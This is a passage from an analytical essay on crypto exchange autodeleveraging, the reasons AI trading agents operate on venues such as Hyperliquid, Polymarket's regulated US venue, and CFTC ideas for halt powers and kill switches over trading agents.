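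On 10 October 2025, a sudden fall in crypto prices triggered autodeleveraging at several exchanges. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs events on Hyperliquid from the exchange's public records. Between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC, Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion of positions, almost $3 million a second, and carried out about 16 rounds of autodeleveraging. This was shortly after 5 p.m. on a Friday in New York, and the US stock exchanges had closed for the weekend.

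Chitra and colleagues estimate that the system took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the losses. The best alternative they tested would have reduced the excess to about $3 million. Critics objected to an earlier version of the analysis because it assessed the exchange against prices that nobody could have known in advance. The $45.0 million to $51.7 million estimate comes from a later paper that separates what the exchange could know at the time from what became clear afterwards.

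Chitra and colleagues also explain why crypto exchanges do not leave such decisions to people. Their customers are anonymous, can withdraw quickly and may be beyond the reach of any court. If an exchange took a weekend to decide who should bear a loss, many would withdraw their money before it decided. An automatic rule assigns the loss immediately, but it treats some people badly.

Autodeleveraging is a halt that the exchange, rather than the agent's owner, imposes on a healthy position. An agent might own $10,000 of a token and hedge it with a $10,000 bet that its price will fall. If the price falls and the exchange closes the profitable bet, the agent still owns the token but has no protection against further falls. The agent's kill switch cannot prevent this, and using it would stop the agent from hedging again. The agent needs an instruction in advance, such as to sell the token whenever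 it loses the hedge.

Some traders seem to have left Hyperliquid over its handling of the day. By the end of November 2025, the value of its outstanding contracts had fallen by nearly half, while Binance and the decentralised exchange Lighter had recovered, according to Chitra. Several commentators blamed the severity of the autodeleveraging, though other causes are possible. If they were right, traders moved because of how an exchange closed their positions, without any regulator being involved. Hyperliquid has since regained its lead. In one week in early November 2026, it traded $62.6 billion and Lighter $19.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Leads Perpetual DEX Trading With $62.581 Billion in Seven Days* (2026).

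The pattern returned on Friday, 4 December 2026, after reports of advances in AI had raised doubts about the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies. *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell about 10% in 30 minutes from around 5:30 p.m. in New York, and that more than 500,000 traders had positions liquidated during the sell-off. EconoTimes' *Crypto Exchanges Liquidate $3.74 Billion in Fifth-Largest Event on Record* (2026) reports that exchanges liquidated $3.74 billion in 24 hours, the fifth-largest total on record. Human override of agents in these markets therefore requires someone on duty on Friday nights and at weekends.

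### Why AI agents trade there

Public contests give some idea of why people run AI agents on these venues. In Alpha Arena, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid without human intervention. The first season began on 18 October 2025, eight days after the liquidations. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1 finished with profits and GPT-5 came last, according to DataFunTalk's *Can LLMs Trade Crypto Profitably?*. In Blockworks' *AI trades on Hyperliquid*, Nof1 said it wanted a test closer to the real world than the usual benchmarks. Nof1's technical post, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, reports that small changes to the instructions affected how the models traded, which is a reason for caution with any agent.

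Hyperliquid lets a program open an account, trade at any hour and leave a record that the public can check, all of which the contest needed. Halt rules on other markets would not have been an obstacle, because a kill switch does not interfere with an agent until someone uses it. Nof1 could also afford to let the models lose the full $60,000 at stake.

*Prediction Arena* (2026) offers a better comparison because it used both kinds of venue. In this benchmark, AI models traded real money on Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, and on Polymarket, within safety limits that the researchers had built in. The differences it reports between the two are practical. For example, Polymarket lets agents buy fractions of a contract, while Kalshi sells only whole ones. Regulation did not keep the agents off Kalshi, and it has not kept AI agents off Robinhood either.

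Leverage is a stronger attraction. Some crypto exchanges let customers take positions worth up to 125 times their collateral, compared with roughly 10 to 15 times for index futures at CME, according to Chitra. At 125 times, a price move of 0.8% against the trader wipes out the collateral.

Continuous hours seem to matter more to people than to programs. When CME closed for the weekend, retail traders' share of volume in Arrakis's markets rose from 12.1% to 28.4%, while arbitrage programs' share fell from 12.5% to 9.2%. Those programs profit from price differences between Hyperliquid and CME, so they have fewer opportunities when CME is shut. They use Hyperliquid, the less-regulated venue, in addition to CME and could not simply move from one to the other.

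The lack of identity checks probably matters most to agents that act alone. A broker asks for the name of a person or company, but a program can create a wallet in seconds without giving one. This anonymity makes an agent harder to halt, because a regulator may see every order on the blockchain without knowing whom to contact.

Fees are further evidence that halt rules have little to do with where people trade. In the cost test for moving venue, a kill switch cost a large firm 0.08 basis points of its trading volume. According to Arrakis, people who trade on Hyperliquid through the MetaMask wallet app pay an extra 10 basis points for convenience, which is 125 times as much. People who accept that fee are not using Hyperliquid to save the cost of a kill switch.

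Regulation still plays a part through other rules. Limits on leverage, identity checks and bans on certain products each take away something crypto traders want. Mandatory human approval of every order would do the same, since agents such as those in Alpha Arena trade with no human involvement.

### Trading that came onshore

Polymarket shows that trading can grow faster on a regulated venue than on an unregulated one. In 2022 the company settled with the CFTC over unregistered contracts and closed its platform to US customers. In 2025 it bought a small CFTC-licensed exchange and used it to return to the US market. By October 2026 the US venue traded about $14.77 billion in a month, according to TickerTracker data cited in EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

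The US venue had probably overtaken the international one by then. Subtracting Kalshi's share from the late-September total leaves about $3.8 billion a week for Polymarket's two venues together, and the US venue averaged $3.3 billion a week in October. The international venue could have stayed ahead only if it had also grown sharply. But the two figures may count trades differently, so the exact date of the change is uncertain.

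It is less clear that anyone moved. Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket doubled between May and July, mostly because of sports (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*). The autumn growth came largely from combination contracts, which pay only if several predictions all come true. These made up 61% of Kalshi's volume on the first full weekend of the American football season (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*). Many of the customers behind this growth were probably new to prediction markets and had never traded on the international venue.

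Volume can also overstate the money involved. If a data service counts each contract at its $1 payout, someone who spends $5 on 100 contracts at 5 cents each adds $100 to the total. Combination contracts are often this cheap because they rarely pay out. Even so, the growth seems inconsistent with the idea that supervision drives trading away. Customers came to a venue with identity checks and a regulator because it was legal, easy to use and sold what they wanted.

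The CFTC may soon offer a similar route to leveraged crypto trading. In August 2026 its chairman, Michael Selig, said he had told staff to explore rules under the agency's existing powers in case a crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, stalled in Congress. Orrick's *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026) reports that one option would let crypto exchanges register as a new type of futures exchange, a "crypto asset market", and offer trading with borrowed money. Law360's *CFTC Floats Framework For Crypto Cos. Offering Leverage* reported that the agency asked for comments in the autumn on a framework for leveraged crypto transactions.

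This could do more for halt powers than a rule aimed at offshore venues. If the Electronic Trading Risk Principles that bind US futures exchanges also applied to the new category, an exchange that registered to offer leverage would have to follow them too.

Blockchain-based platforms are a harder case because a developer may have no power to stop a trade once the software is running. Selig has also told staff to work with these platforms' developers on ways to offer the software legally. The CFTC could give the duty to whoever can stop a trade, such as a builder, a group of key-holders or the validators, but it would then have to decide what to do about platforms where nobody can. At the October forum on agents, Selig asked how regulators could identify the customer behind an agent's trades, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*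 (2026). Regulators would need a name to find the person who can switch an agent off, although a wallet address is enough to freeze its coins on some blockchains.
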